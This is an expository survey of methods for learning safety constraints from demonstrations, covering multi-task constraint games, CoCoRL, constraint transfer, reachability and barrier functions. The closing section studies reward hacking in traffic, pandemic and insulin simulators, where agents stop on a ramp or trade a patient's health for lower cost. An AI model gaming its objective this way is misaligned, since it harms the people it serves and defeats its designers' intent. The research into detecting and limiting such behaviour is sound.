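The accuracy of a learned constraint can be a poor guide to how safely the policy behaves. On the half-cheetah, the network distinguishes forbidden from permitted positions almost perfectly, but the policy still spends 54 steps in every 1,000 beyond the limit, presumably because of a fault in training the policy rather than in the constraint. With the limit on the ant's joint speeds, the network does only slightly better than guessing, yet violations fall by four fifths and the ant earns more reward than with ICSDICE. Filtering the training data with a poor constraint may still leave mostly behaviour that resembles the demonstrations, which is enough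 for a robot that keeps doing the same task in the same place.

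## Learning one safety constraint from demonstrations of many tasks

A constraint that forbids nearly everything the demonstrator did not do may leave a robot no permitted way to do a new task in the same place. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, try to avoid this by learning a single constraint from demonstrations of several tasks. Their example is a kitchen robot, which should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

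### Why a single task leads to too many bans

Inverse constraint learning searches for a constraint that penalises the learner's policy more than it penalises the demonstrator. Reinforcement learning algorithms often include a bonus for random behaviour, which gives the policy at least a small probability of visiting every reachable state. Penalising any state the demonstrator never entered therefore increases the difference between the two penalties, so the constraint that maximises this difference forbids all such states, whether or not they are dangerous.

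A wrong assumption about the demonstrator's goal can also lead a method to forbid safe states. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) use a variant of Kim and colleagues' method to train safety filters, which change a controller's commands only as much as safety requires. Their method replaces the task reward with a reference controller that ignores safety, and it attributes the demonstrator's departures from that controller to a hidden constraint. If the demonstrator departs from the controller in a safe area for some other reason, the method wrongly forbids the states the controller would have visited there.

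Demonstrations of other tasks provide better evidence of which bans are mistaken than loosening the constraint does, because a person who avoids the lawn on one errand may walk across it on another. A designer could loosen the constraint with the term that Anwar and colleagues use to favour permission, but that term contains no information about which bans are mistaken. Papadopoulos and Vouros warn of the opposite failure to banning too much, in which a learner pursues high rewards through states whose safety is uncertain.

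### A game with one policy per task

Kim and colleagues assume that the tasks share an environment and a hidden constraint but have different rewards, all of which the learner knows. They treat learning as a game between a set of policies, one per task, and an opponent that chooses the constraint. Each round has two steps:

1. For each task, constrained reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward whose total cost under the current constraint is at most zero.
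2. The opponent chooses the constraint that charges these policies, and those from earlier rounds, as much as possible relative to the demonstrators, averaged over all tasks. A regularisation term stops the choice from swinging wildly between rounds.

The opponent may choose only constraints under which every demonstrator's total cost is at most zero. Written as one formula, the game is

max over c, min over π₁ … π_K, max over λ₁ … λ_K of the sum over k of [J_{rₖ−λₖc}(π_E,ₖ) − J_{rₖ−λₖc}(πₖ)]

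where K is the number of tasks and π_E,ₖ is the demonstrator's policy on task k. With one task, this is the problem that Hugessen and colleagues simplified. With several, all tasks share the cost function c, but each has its own multiplier λₖ.

Suppose the person in the garden also runs a second errand, to a bench. The quickest way there crosses the flower bed, but the person crosses the lawn instead. With no constraint yet, the robot crosses the flower bed on both errands. The person never does, so the opponent penalizes crossing it, and the robot switches to the lawn on both errands. If the opponent had seen only the first errand, it could now ban the lawn as well, which is the mistake Scobee and Sastry's algorithm made in the same garden. The second errand rules this out, because the ban would penalize the person's own route to the bench. The robot therefore continues to cross the lawn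 on the first errand, for a return of 6, compared with the person's return of 5 on the path.

Kim and colleagues tested a looser version, which trains a neural network to output 1 for the learner's steps and −1 for the demonstrator's, so a state that both visit gets a value in between. The policies start as imitations of the demonstrator to save training time.

### What the game guarantees

For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that the learner can earn at least as much reward as the demonstrator while being nearly as safe. In this version, the cost threshold is the cost of the demonstrator's behaviour under the current constraint. The demonstrator's policy is therefore always permitted, so the best permitted policy earns at least as much reward.

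The safety half of the proof assumes that the opponent can choose the true constraint. If the learner's policies kept breaking that constraint more than the demonstrator did, the opponent would do better by choosing it. Over many rounds, a good opponent does almost as well on average as if it had played the best single constraint throughout. So in at least one round, the policy breaks the true constraint more than the demonstrator does by at most a small amount, which shrinks towards zero as the game continues.

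The demonstrator must be safe but need not be optimal, and this assumption suits human data better than the maximum entropy model does. But the proof assumes that constrained reinforcement learning always finds the best policy and that there are enough recordings to measure the demonstrator's costs exactly. The proof also does not identify which round is good, so the algorithm picks one using held-out data.

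The learned constraint may still differ from the true one. To recover the true one exactly, the algorithm would need to determine a separate cost for every state-action pair. A policy's total cost is linear in these costs, so each demonstrator who reaches the cost limit provides one linear equation, and solving for every cost takes as many independent equations as there are pairs. A 10-by-10 grid with four moves has 400 pairs, so it would need 400 demonstrator policies that reach the limit and provide independent equations.

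The policies are suitable only if each is optimal for its task, none is a mixture of the others, and each task has an unsafe policy that would have earned more reward. The result also excludes policies on the edge of the set of possible ones. In a finite environment, this means the demonstrator must sometimes take every available action in every reachable state, which someone who strictly obeys a ban can't do. Kim and colleagues regard exact recovery as too strong a goal.

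### How many tasks are enough

A robot only needs accurate costs in the places its tasks are likely to take it. Kim and colleagues assume that tasks come at random from some distribution and ask how many the learner must see to do well on average on new ones. To estimate how much each candidate constraint charges the learner relative to the demonstrator, the number of tasks must be at least, up to a constant,

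log(N/δ) × (2T)² / ε²

where N is the number of candidate constraints, δ the acceptable probability of failure, T the number of steps in a task and ε the acceptable error in total cost.

With 1,000 candidates, a 5 per cent chance of failure, tasks of 10 steps (T = 10) and an error of 1, the formula gives about 4,000 tasks, since the natural logarithm of 1,000/0.05 is about 9.9 and (2T)² is 400. The constant matters somewhat, as Hoeffding's inequality, the standard result behind the formula, gives about 2,100 tasks if each step's cost lies between 0 and 1, and about 8,500 if it lies between −1 and 1.

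For a small grid, 4,000 tasks is more than the 400 policies needed for exact recovery. But the formula does not depend on the size of the environment, and the tasks can be any random sample. Even a million candidates would raise the number of tasks needed only to about 6,700. Halving the error quadruples the number of tasks needed.

The resulting guarantee is also weak. The theorem allows the learner's average true cost on new tasks to exceed the demonstrators' by 3εT plus any remaining training error, and its average reward to fall short of theirs by 2εT. In this example, 3εT and 2εT equal 30 and 20. The totals of two policies on a 10-step task can differ by at most 20, so the guarantee excludes no possible outcome. Reducing ε to 0.1 would lower these amounts to 3 and 2, but the formula would then give about 400,000 tasks.

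### Speed limits, boundaries and a maze

In all of Kim and colleagues' experiments, programs with access to the true constraint generated the demonstrations. Two experiments used a single task, in which a simulated ant earned reward for moving in one direction. In one experiment, a hidden rule limited the ant's speed to 0.75. In the other, a hidden rule kept it on one side of a sloping line. The learning algorithm was given the form of each rule and had to find one number, the speed limit or the slope.

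The table gives the error in that number, followed by the learner's reward and true cost relative to the demonstrator's. Kim and colleagues also tested their adaptation of Glen Chou's method, which estimates the constraint only once.

| Rule and method | Error | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, after 1 round | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Speed, after 10 rounds | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed, adapted Chou method | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |
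| Position, after 1 round | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Position, after 10 rounds | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Position, adapted Chou method | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |

Over ten rounds, the game recovered both numbers almost exactly, and the learner earned more reward than the demonstrator. It was safer than the demonstrator under the position rule and slightly less safe under the speed rule. When the researchers added random noise to the demonstrator's actions, the game no longer recovered the exact numbers, but the learner still earned more reward than the demonstrator and was just as safe. One task was enough here because the learner could choose only among very simple constraints, none of which could forbid everything the demonstrator hadn't done.

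In the multi-task experiment, the ant could walk through the maze's walls, but each step inside a wall had a cost of 1. The ant started from the top or bottom left, and each of the ten tasks had its goal in a different cell of the right-hand column. Kim and colleagues published maps of the learned walls on a 10-by-10 grid. In the real maze, 64 of these cells are open. The table shows the number of mistakes in the maps.

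| How the constraint was learned | Open cells marked as wall | Goal cells blocked |
|---|---|---|
| From one task | 15 | 7 of 10 |
| Ten single-task constraints, averaged | 16 | 6 of 10 |
| Ten single-task constraints, taking the maximum | 33 | 10 of 10 |
| From all ten tasks together | 0 | 0 of 10 |

Every map includes all the real walls, so the only errors are safe cells marked as forbidden. Combining ten separately learned constraints does not remove these errors, probably because a cell that the demonstrator enters on only one task can still look forbidden on the other nine. Training on all the tasks together lets a visit on one task count as evidence that the cell is allowed on every task.

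After a single round, the policies trained with the shared constraint matched the demonstrators' reward and violations across the ten tasks. Ten tasks are far fewer than the bound would suggest, but the bound covers the worst case and the maze is small. The experiment held back no goals for testing, so the accurate map is the only evidence that the constraint would work for a new goal. All the tasks also used the same maze and the same robot. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that the learned constraint depends on how the demonstrator's robot moves, which limits its use on a different robot.

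### Mixing safe behaviour when the rewards are unknown

Kim and colleagues need to know the reward for every demonstrated task. That is often unrealistic for human drivers, who have different destinations and preferences about speed. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, CoCoRL, that doesn't need these rewards. It relies on the fact that if two policies each keep their average costs within the limits, any mixture of them does too.

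Suppose one driver breaks the speed limit in 16 per cent of steps and never follows too closely, while another follows too closely in 16 per cent of steps and never speeds. The true rule allows up to 20 per cent of each, so both drivers are safe. Someone who drives like each of them half the time will speed in 8 per cent of steps and follow too closely in 8 per cent, which must also be safe. CoCoRL permits all policies whose average features match some mixture of the demonstrations, and uses standard constrained reinforcement learning to find the best of them for a new reward.

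The method guarantees safety if the demonstrations are safe, the costs are weighted sums of known features, and the averages are accurate. But it can be very restrictive. With only these two drivers, it would forbid speeding and following closely in 16 per cent of steps, although the true rule allows that. It would even forbid driving without doing either, because nothing in the data shows that either is bad.

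Lindner and colleagues also prove that a simpler approach, learning one penalty to add to every task's reward, can be impossible even when the rewards are known. A version of their proof uses a delivery robot that can leave by a left or a right gate. The neighbours on each side will tolerate at most half the deliveries, so the robot must split them evenly. On the first task, leaving by either gate earns 1, and on the second, the left gate earns 0 and the right gate earns 1. An even split is optimal only if both gates are worth the same after the penalty. The first task therefore requires equal penalties on the two gates, but the second requires the right gate's penalty to be higher by 1, so no single penalty works for both tasks.

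Kim and colleagues reply that this result does not apply to their method, which scales the constraint differently for each task. In the example, the method can put the cost on the right gate, with a multiplier of 0 on the first task and 1 on the second. The need for different multipliers also explains why Hugessen and colleagues could fold the multiplier into the cost only for a single task. But the game learns just one cost function, and the example has two limits, so a cost on the right gate does not stop the robot from sending every delivery through the left gate on the first task.

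### Can mixtures handle a new task?

Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL makes the learner replay earlier behaviour, so it cannot generalise meaningfully and may do extremely badly on a new task. For example, a robot that has seen only left and right turns would seem unable to combine them to drive straight.

Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no set of policies larger than the mixtures of demonstrated policies is guaranteed to be safe, because the demonstrations are always consistent with a constraint that forbids everything else. Kim and colleagues can permit more policies only because they assume that the rewards are known and that the constraint belongs to a limited class. Lindner and colleagues also prove that the loss from allowing only mixtures disappears as demonstrations accumulate, if the demonstrators are optimal or nearly so and new tasks resemble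 the demonstrated ones.

In a simulated four-way intersection, CoCoRL learned from synthetic demonstrations of cars turning left or right, then had to drive a car straight on. The policies it found were safe, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned high rewards. When the optimiser failed to find any permitted policy, the car defaulted to waiting at the intersection.

This worked because Lindner and colleagues gave the method only four features: speeding, following too closely, crashing and leaving the road. A car going straight can match a mixture of the demonstrations on all four. If the features had included the direction of travel, no mixture of left and right turns would have matched a car going straight, and Kim and colleagues' objection would have held. CoCoRL can therefore generalise to a new task if the designer knows which features matter for safety, but a designer who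 has forgotten about flower beds would not know to include them.

No experiment directly compares CoCoRL with Kim and colleagues' game. Lindner and colleagues did test CoCoRL against inverse reinforcement learning with known rewards and a shared penalty. In 10-by-10 grid worlds, this baseline produced unsafe policies, while CoCoRL's were consistently safe. The baseline lacks the separate multipliers used in Kim and colleagues' game, so its failure is weak evidence about how the game would perform.

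### Demonstrators with different preferences

Recordings of people often come without labels, so a designer may not know which ones reflect the same preferences. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, extend the approach of Scobee and Sastry to this situation. Their algorithm, MOCI, assumes that the demonstrators fall into a fixed number of types, each with its own preferences, and that all of them obey the same bans. It repeats three steps:

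1. Estimate the probability that each recording came from each type.
2. Adjust each type's preferences to fit the recordings that probably belong to it.
3. Ban unvisited states one at a time, as long as each ban makes the recordings as a whole sufficiently more likely.

Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on small grids with grass, rocks and forbidden water. They combined ten simulated routes from a demonstrator who prefers grass and ten from one who prefers rocks. On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI's inferred bans had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a version of maximum likelihood constraint inference and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method. If each square counts as either banned or permitted, these errors correspond to about 0.7, 6 and 9 wrong squares out of 25.

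Separating the two types seems to contribute little to this advantage. When Shah and colleagues ran MOCI with a single type, its error averaged 0.0267 over 50 repetitions, compared with 0.0233 for two types, and the errors varied a lot between repetitions in both cases. MOCI may instead improve on the earlier methods because it learns the preferences, whereas they take the reward as given.

MOCI needs the number of types specified in advance, and it can infer only absolute bans. It also still infers false bans. On a 6-by-6 grid, it banned the water but also several harmless squares that neither demonstrator had visited. The grass-lover and the rock-lover start in the same corner and finish in the same corner, so there are squares that neither has any reason to enter. In contrast, Kim and colleagues' ten goals sent the demonstrator to different parts of the maze.

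## Reusing a repair in a changed environment

Most tests of a repair use the environment where an algorithm learned it, but a designer usually wants the repair to work in other environments too, where layouts or rewards may differ. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared how well learned constraints and learned correction terms transfer from a source environment, where the demonstrator worked, to a target environment with different rewards or transition probabilities. Their concept of a correction term covers both Reward Gap Minimization and the simplified method of Hugessen and colleagues, which folds the multiplier into the cost.

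### A penalty that stops working

Suppose an agent can take an unsafe path with a reward of 2 or a safe path with a reward of 1, and the demonstrator takes the safe one. A correction of −1.5 to the unsafe path's reward explains this choice. In the target environment, the unsafe path has a reward of 2.5 and the safe path has a reward of 0.5.

| | Unsafe path | Safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Source, task reward | 2 | 1 |
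| Source, with the correction | 0.5 | 1 |
| Target, task reward | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Target, with the correction | 1 | 0.5 |

With the old correction, the agent takes the unsafe path in the target environment. An agent that had learned a ban on that path would take the safe path in both environments. Constrained reinforcement learning enforces the ban by raising the multiplier on the constraint. If the unsafe path has a constraint cost of 1, the multiplier must exceed 1 in the source environment and 2 in the target.

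Any penalty above 1 explains the demonstration, and any penalty above 2 would still have worked after this change. The failure therefore depends on which penalty the algorithm learned, as it did with the flower bed. The general theorem that Yue and colleagues prove also depends on the correction learned. A given correction fails if the change of environment raises the long-term value of an unsafe action, compared with every alternative, by more than the margin the correction left in the source environment.

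They also give the example of a small grid with a discount factor of 0.7, a reward of 10 at the goal and a forbidden square on the direct route. With a correction of −3 on that square, the direct route is worth 1.9 where the agent must choose and the detour is worth 2.4, so the agent takes the detour. The target environment doubles the goal reward to 20 and makes some moves unreliable. With the same correction, the direct route is now worth 6.8 and the detour about 4.05, so the agent enters the forbidden square.

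Part of this failure comes only from a change of units. If the designer had also doubled the correction, to −6, the direct route would be worth 3.8 and the agent would still take the detour. In the two-path example, one payoff rose and the other fell, so more than the units changed. A larger correction would still work there, but the payoffs did not change by a common factor that the designer could use to scale it.

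### Where a ban keeps its force

A learned constraint can also miss unsafe actions. Yue and colleagues assume the demonstrator is optimal, so any action that would have earned more reward than the demonstrator's own must break a rule. The learned cost function has to penalize those actions, but it need not penalize unsafe actions that would have earned less, because the demonstrator had no reason to take them anyway.

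For a hard constraint (a threshold of zero), they prove that the learned cost blocks every action that is unsafe and tempting in both the source and target environments. The guarantee doesn't cover other actions. Suppose the garden has a second flower bed behind the shed, on the 9-step route. The person never goes that way because it is slow, so the recordings contain no evidence about the second bed. If the target garden has a shortcut behind the shed, the robot may go through that bed.

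With a soft constraint, whose threshold is above zero, the guarantee no longer holds even inside the overlap. Suppose crossing a square has a true cost of 1 and the threshold is 0.8, leaving out a discount factor common to all the numbers. In the source environment, the algorithm could learn a cost of 0.85, which rules out the crossing. In the target environment, the move onto the square succeeds only 90 per cent of the time. The learned expected cost drops to 0.765, below the threshold, so the agent attempts the crossing, although the true expected cost of 0.9 is above the threshold. The guarantee holds again if the transition probabilities stay the same and the demonstrator's old policy is still optimal.

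Soft constraints still have an advantage over correction terms when the task reward changes, because the cost of any given behaviour stays the same. In one of their grid worlds, Yue and colleagues set a threshold of 0.015 and raised the goal reward from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The correction term kept the agent within the threshold up to a reward of 1.4 and failed from 1.6 onwards, while the learned cost function worked at every reward tested.

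### Fewer samples for the correction term

In the source environment, correction terms take fewer queries to learn than constraints. Yue and colleagues consider a learner that can query any state and action to observe the next state and what the demonstrator would do. They bound the number of queries it needs to approximate the whole set of repairs consistent with the demonstrator's behaviour. The bound for constraints is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is about 11 for γ = 0.7 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99.

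The extra factor comes from estimating which untaken actions would have earned more reward than the demonstrator's. Errors in that estimate carry over into the cost function. But both figures are upper bounds, so they do not prove that learning a constraint must take more samples. The set-up also makes both methods' task easier than learning from recordings of a person, which show her choices only in the states she visited.

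### Four grids and a half-cheetah

The main experiments used four 7-by-7 grid worlds in which the agent had to reach a goal without entering forbidden squares. In the source environments, 5 per cent of moves were random and the goal was worth 1. In the target environments, 10 per cent of moves were random and the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 and 15 respectively.

The correction term converged faster in the source environments, but it led the agent into forbidden squares in all four target environments. With the learned constraint, the cost fell to zero and the reward rose to that of an expert trained on the true rule.

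These tests probably overstate the difference. The goal was the only source of reward, so raising its value from 1 to 15 has the same effect as dividing the correction by 15. A designer who knew about the change could multiply the correction by 15, and the additional random moves would then be the only remaining difficulty. Yue and colleagues do not report testing this. A constraint method still has the practical advantage that it makes the adjustment automatically when it finds the new multiplier.

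An appendix reports a test on the half-cheetah with a forbidden region behind it. The target environment multiplied the rewards by 1.1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every observation. The correction term again learned faster in the source environment but failed to prevent violations in the target, where the learned constraint did better. A 10 per cent change in reward is much more realistic than a fifteenfold one, but the test covered one robot with three random seeds and used the basic version of Hugessen and colleagues' method, without the later changes that improved its training.

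Yue and colleagues also bound how much performance an agent loses by using the learned cost function in a target environment with the same true constraint. The bound grows with the error in the learned cost and with the difference in transition probabilities between the two environments. One term grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter, so the bound is probably too loose to help with long tasks.

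### States from which failure is unavoidable

A ban can fail when the way the robot moves changes, even if the hazard stays in the same place. A car travelling at speed v and braking at rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses this formula to show that a robot can be clear of a wall but already unable to avoid hitting it.

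Take two cars approaching a wall at 20 metres per second.

| Car | Braking rate | Stopping distance | When 35 metres from the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 8 m/s² | 25 m | Can still stop |
| Heavy | 4 m/s² | 50 m | Will hit the wall |

Both drivers follow the same rule of not hitting the wall. But no safe recording of the heavy car can show it 35 metres from the wall at this speed, so an algorithm that learns from the heavy car's driver will treat that state as forbidden.

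Qadri and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. A driver who avoids the wall and a driver who avoids every state from which a crash is unavoidable have the same best policies, so it is impossible to tell from their demonstrations which rule each one follows. An idealised version of Kim and colleagues' game needs only a single round to recover the larger set of states, which control theorists call the backward reachable tube. The proof assumes that the demonstrations cover all the remaining safe states, which is more plausible with many tasks than with one.

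If the heavy car's constraint is reused for the light car, the light car has to start braking 50 metres from the wall, although 25 would be enough. If it starts 35 metres away at full speed, no policy satisfies the constraint.

In the other direction, the light car's constraint permits the heavy car to travel at 20 metres per second when it is 35 metres from the wall. Whether this causes a crash depends on how the heavy car uses the constraint. A planner that applies it to all future states, with a correct model of the heavy car's brakes, will still start braking at 50 metres, because braking any later would take the car into forbidden states closer to the wall. A system that checks only the current state would let the car continue until it was too close to the wall to stop.

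To test the theory, Qadri and colleagues trained two simulated cars to drive around a circular obstacle while a disturbance pushed them off course. The agile car could reverse faster than the disturbance could push it, while the other could not hold its position. Each car's demonstrations came from about 200 start and goal positions. The constraint learned from each car resembled that car's set of unavoidable failures, which a standard solver had computed from the true obstacle. This set was almost the same as the obstacle for the agile car and larger than the obstacle for the other.

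They suggest that the frequent use of agile robots in earlier experiments has hidden the difference. They did not train new policies under a constraint transferred from one car to the other, so their conclusions about transfer are theoretical.

This result weakens the case for moving bans between environments. The ban in the two-path example still works when the payoffs change, but a ban learned from a sluggish robot makes an agile one too cautious. In the reverse case, the sluggish robot cannot recover from some states that the agile one can, and those states lie outside the overlap where Yue and colleagues guarantee protection. Their experiments could hardly have revealed either problem. An agent on a grid has no momentum, and the half-cheetah kept the same body in both environments. The Ant's constraint transferred well to other robots, but its network relied mainly on position and so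 could encode little about how quickly the Ant could stop.

Knowing exactly where a hazard is is not always enough to avoid it either. Zhang and colleagues gave a route planner the true obstacle maps of their four mazes, but the simulated robot still spent up to 6 per cent of its time inside obstacles because the controller following the planned route cut corners.

### Demonstrations from several kinds of robot

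Qadri and colleagues propose learning a separate constraint from each of several robots and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. With the two cars, this would give the light car's constraint. The most agile demonstrator limits how closely the result can match the true hazard, but the method would remove the extra restrictions learned from the heavy car.

The choice of demonstrators affects how many recordings this takes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of learning a whole reward that works under any dynamics (transition probabilities). The method first collects demonstrations under each available set of dynamics in turn, then requests more under whichever set would most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. In the experiments, this significantly reduced the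 number of demonstrations needed. The paper also proves a guarantee for transfer to any dynamics, at a rate that does not depend on how many sets are available. The method does not learn a separate constraint, so this guarantee does not carry over directly to bans.

Human demonstrations given by remote control raise a similar difficulty. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) gives the example of a robot arm whose operator must switch joystick modes to move it along different axes. The joystick makes even a competent operator's recorded movements inefficient. A constraint learner could mistake a movement that is awkward with the joystick for one that a rule forbids. The paper's method instead learns how close each observation is to the goal, and lets the robot look for quicker routes where it can trust that estimate.

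### Barrier functions from demonstrations

For a safety filter, which overrides a controller only where safety requires it, a constraint that includes unavoidable failures is useful. Such filters often rely on a control barrier function B, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. At every moment, the filter permits only actions that satisfy

rate of change of B ≥ −αB

where α is a positive constant. As B gets closer to zero, it may fall only more and more slowly, so a robot that starts in the safe region stays there. Suppose a robot can stop instantly, B is its distance from a wall in metres, and α is 1 per second. At 2 metres from the wall it may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and at half a metre, at up to half a metre per second.

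Distance alone would not work as a barrier function for a car with weak brakes, because at some point no available action would satisfy the condition. The function has to be negative wherever a crash is unavoidable, and by the theorem above, inverse constraint learning recovers that set of states.

Yang and Sibai build on this result by using a learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then training a barrier function on the labels. They compared it with a barrier trained on the true labels and with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, followed by the percentage that reached the goal.

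| System | ROCBF | Learned constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car with steering | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

The learned labels were nearly as good as the true ones on the pendulum and the car, but much worse on the quadrotor. A shortcut that speeds up training accounts for part of that gap, and without it the quadrotor crashed in 9.3 per cent of runs. Programs with their own safety filters produced all the demonstrations. The method also needs a model of the system's dynamics.

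None of these tests changed the dynamics after training. A barrier function for one car will probably work poorly for another, for the same reason a learned constraint would. Even for the point robot, which can stop instantly, the constraint also marked areas far from the obstacle as forbidden, because the demonstrations had stayed close to the obstacle. The constraint would wrongly restrict a new task that started in one of those areas.

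Other papers change what data these methods need. *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (2025) builds neural barrier functions from stored demonstrations. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) criticises earlier methods for requiring recorded actions and a predefined unsafe set, though Yang and Sibai infer the unsafe set. Its own method uses observations without recorded actions or safety labels, and learns the barrier function while the agent learns to imitate. This could make it easier to use videos of people, which show behaviour without the commands that produced it.

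### Separating the rule from the task

Learned constraints can also transfer badly because they absorb parts of the original task, a problem that Jang and colleagues address. Their method needs only the features that the task reward may depend on, such as the positions of a tray and its destination, rather than the exact reward. It infers a total reward from the demonstrations, then finds the permitted task reward whose policy is closest to the policy for the total reward. The rest of the total reward becomes the constraint.

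In a new environment, the designer supplies a new task reward, and constrained reinforcement learning treats the remainder as a cost. The cost threshold is the highest cost of any demonstrated step, and training finds a new multiplier. The method learns something like a correction term but reuses it as a constraint, which should prevent the failure in the two-path example.

The main test was to carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt more than 15 degrees. A program trained on the true rule provided 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. Jang and colleagues tested their method in 6,000 simulated environments with three types of object. Half of the environments had start and goal positions unlike those in the demonstrations. The method succeeded in up to 89.1 per cent of cases. Anwar and colleagues' method did about as well as two other constraint learners when the start and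 goal resembled the demonstrations, but all three succeeded much less often with new objects.

In two further simulated tasks, the robot had to stay a certain distance from a curved wall in one and press on a curved surface with at least a certain force in the other. On 100 new curves for each task, the method had the lowest violation rate of those tested. In a separate test, its learned constraint had almost no correlation with the true task reward, whereas the constraints from the other methods correlated strongly with it. This supports the explanation that the other methods had learned parts of the task as constraints.

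The researchers also tested a real robot arm, which learned a constraint from 16 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and then carried an unfamiliar T-shaped object without tilting it far. In another test, the arm followed a new 3D-printed wall, using a constraint and a policy learned in simulation. Both tests only showed feasibility, and the researchers published no success rates. Trained policies again replaced human demonstrators.

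The choice of measurements probably helped too. The algorithm had access to the object's tilt and the distance to the wall, which keep their meaning when the object or the wall changes, unlike a fixed position on the floor. Training a new policy for each new environment also let the agent adapt to how the new object moved.

Some rules depend on the order of events rather than on any single measurement. *ILCL* (2025) learns such rules as logical formulas and trains policies with them in new environments. In one simulated task, a gripper fits a peg into a shallow hole, and in the test environments the hole is tilted by 45 or 90 degrees in either direction.

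## Traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators: staying close to a reference policy

A learned constraint or correction is least reliable in states the demonstrator never visited. A designer can keep the agent out of those states by penalizing departures from a reference policy. The main tests of such penalties use simulators that Pan and colleagues assembled to study reward hacking.

### What agents do in the simulators

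In the traffic simulator, cars join a highway from an on-ramp. Most follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how people speed up and brake, and the agent sets the acceleration of the rest. This is the highway merge where rewarding average speed led the agent to stop on the ramp.

The pandemic simulator models the spread of COVID-19 in a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day the agent sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and decides whether to raise, lower or keep the current level of restrictions. The task reward covers health and the economy but omits the political consequences of restrictions. Larger policy networks learned to impose restrictions before many people were visibly ill. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues point out that strict rules without clear signs of infection may cause public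 unrest.

In the insulin simulator, the agent treats a patient with type 1 diabetes and chooses a dose every five minutes. Pan and colleagues rewarded it for reducing health risk and scored it on cost, counting $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used so much insulin that treatment became more expensive overall. The later studies below instead reward low cost and score the agent on the patient's health, so an agent that hacks the reward harms the patient.

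In four of the five cases where true reward fell, it fell abruptly as the policy network grew, so a designer testing smaller networks would have had little warning.

### A reward that works for ordinary behaviour

Average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow as long as people drive normally. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a definition of reward hacking on this observation. They call a task reward r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a task reward produces a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy.

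Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy imitates a rather erratic person, and crossing the flower bed now carries a hidden penalty of 10.

| Route | How often the reference policy takes it | Task return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 75% | 5 | 5 |
| Behind the shed | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Flower bed | 5% | 7 | −3 |

The correlation is 0.41 because the two returns agree on the path and the slow route behind the shed, which make up most of the behaviour. The reference policy has an average true return of 3.8. An agent that optimises the task reward always crosses the flowers and gets a true return of −3.

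Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much true reward a new policy π gains over the reference policy:

[J_true(π) − J_true(π_ref)] / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × ( [J_task(π) − J_task(π_ref)] / σ_task − √((1 − r²) × χ²) )

Here J is the discounted average reward per step, and σ_true and σ_task are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² compares the two policies' occupancy measures by averaging ρ_π/ρ_ref − 1 over the new policy's occupancy measure. The penalty is therefore larger for a policy that does something three times as often as the reference policy than for one that does it twice as often.

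The proof considers the part of the task reward that the true reward does not explain. If the task reward is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, this part has a variance of 1 − r². Moving to a new policy can raise the average of this part by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any gain in task reward beyond this amount must come with a gain in true reward.

This suggests training the agent to maximise

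J_task(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_task × √(1 − r²)

In the garden, λ is about 1.56. The best policy under this objective takes the path 91 per cent of the time, crosses the flowers 9 per cent of the time and never goes behind the shed. The theorem guarantees a gain in true return of at least 0.25, and the actual gain is 0.45. The robot tramples the flowers almost twice as often as before, but the time it saves by avoiding the shed more than makes up for this. The guarantee covers only the true return, so it would not satisfy a designer who wanted to ban trampling altogether.

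The theorem requires the new policy to do only things that the reference policy sometimes does. If the person never crossed the flowers, the task and true returns would agree on everything the person did. Their correlation would be 1 and λ would be zero, so all the protection would come from this requirement.

A designer also cannot calculate r, because she cannot measure the true reward. Setting λ to σ_task is high enough for any correlation, but the penalty is then always at least as large as the gain in task reward, so the agent has no incentive to improve on the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues show that, even with the right λ, there are environments where a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero.

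### Similar actions, different states

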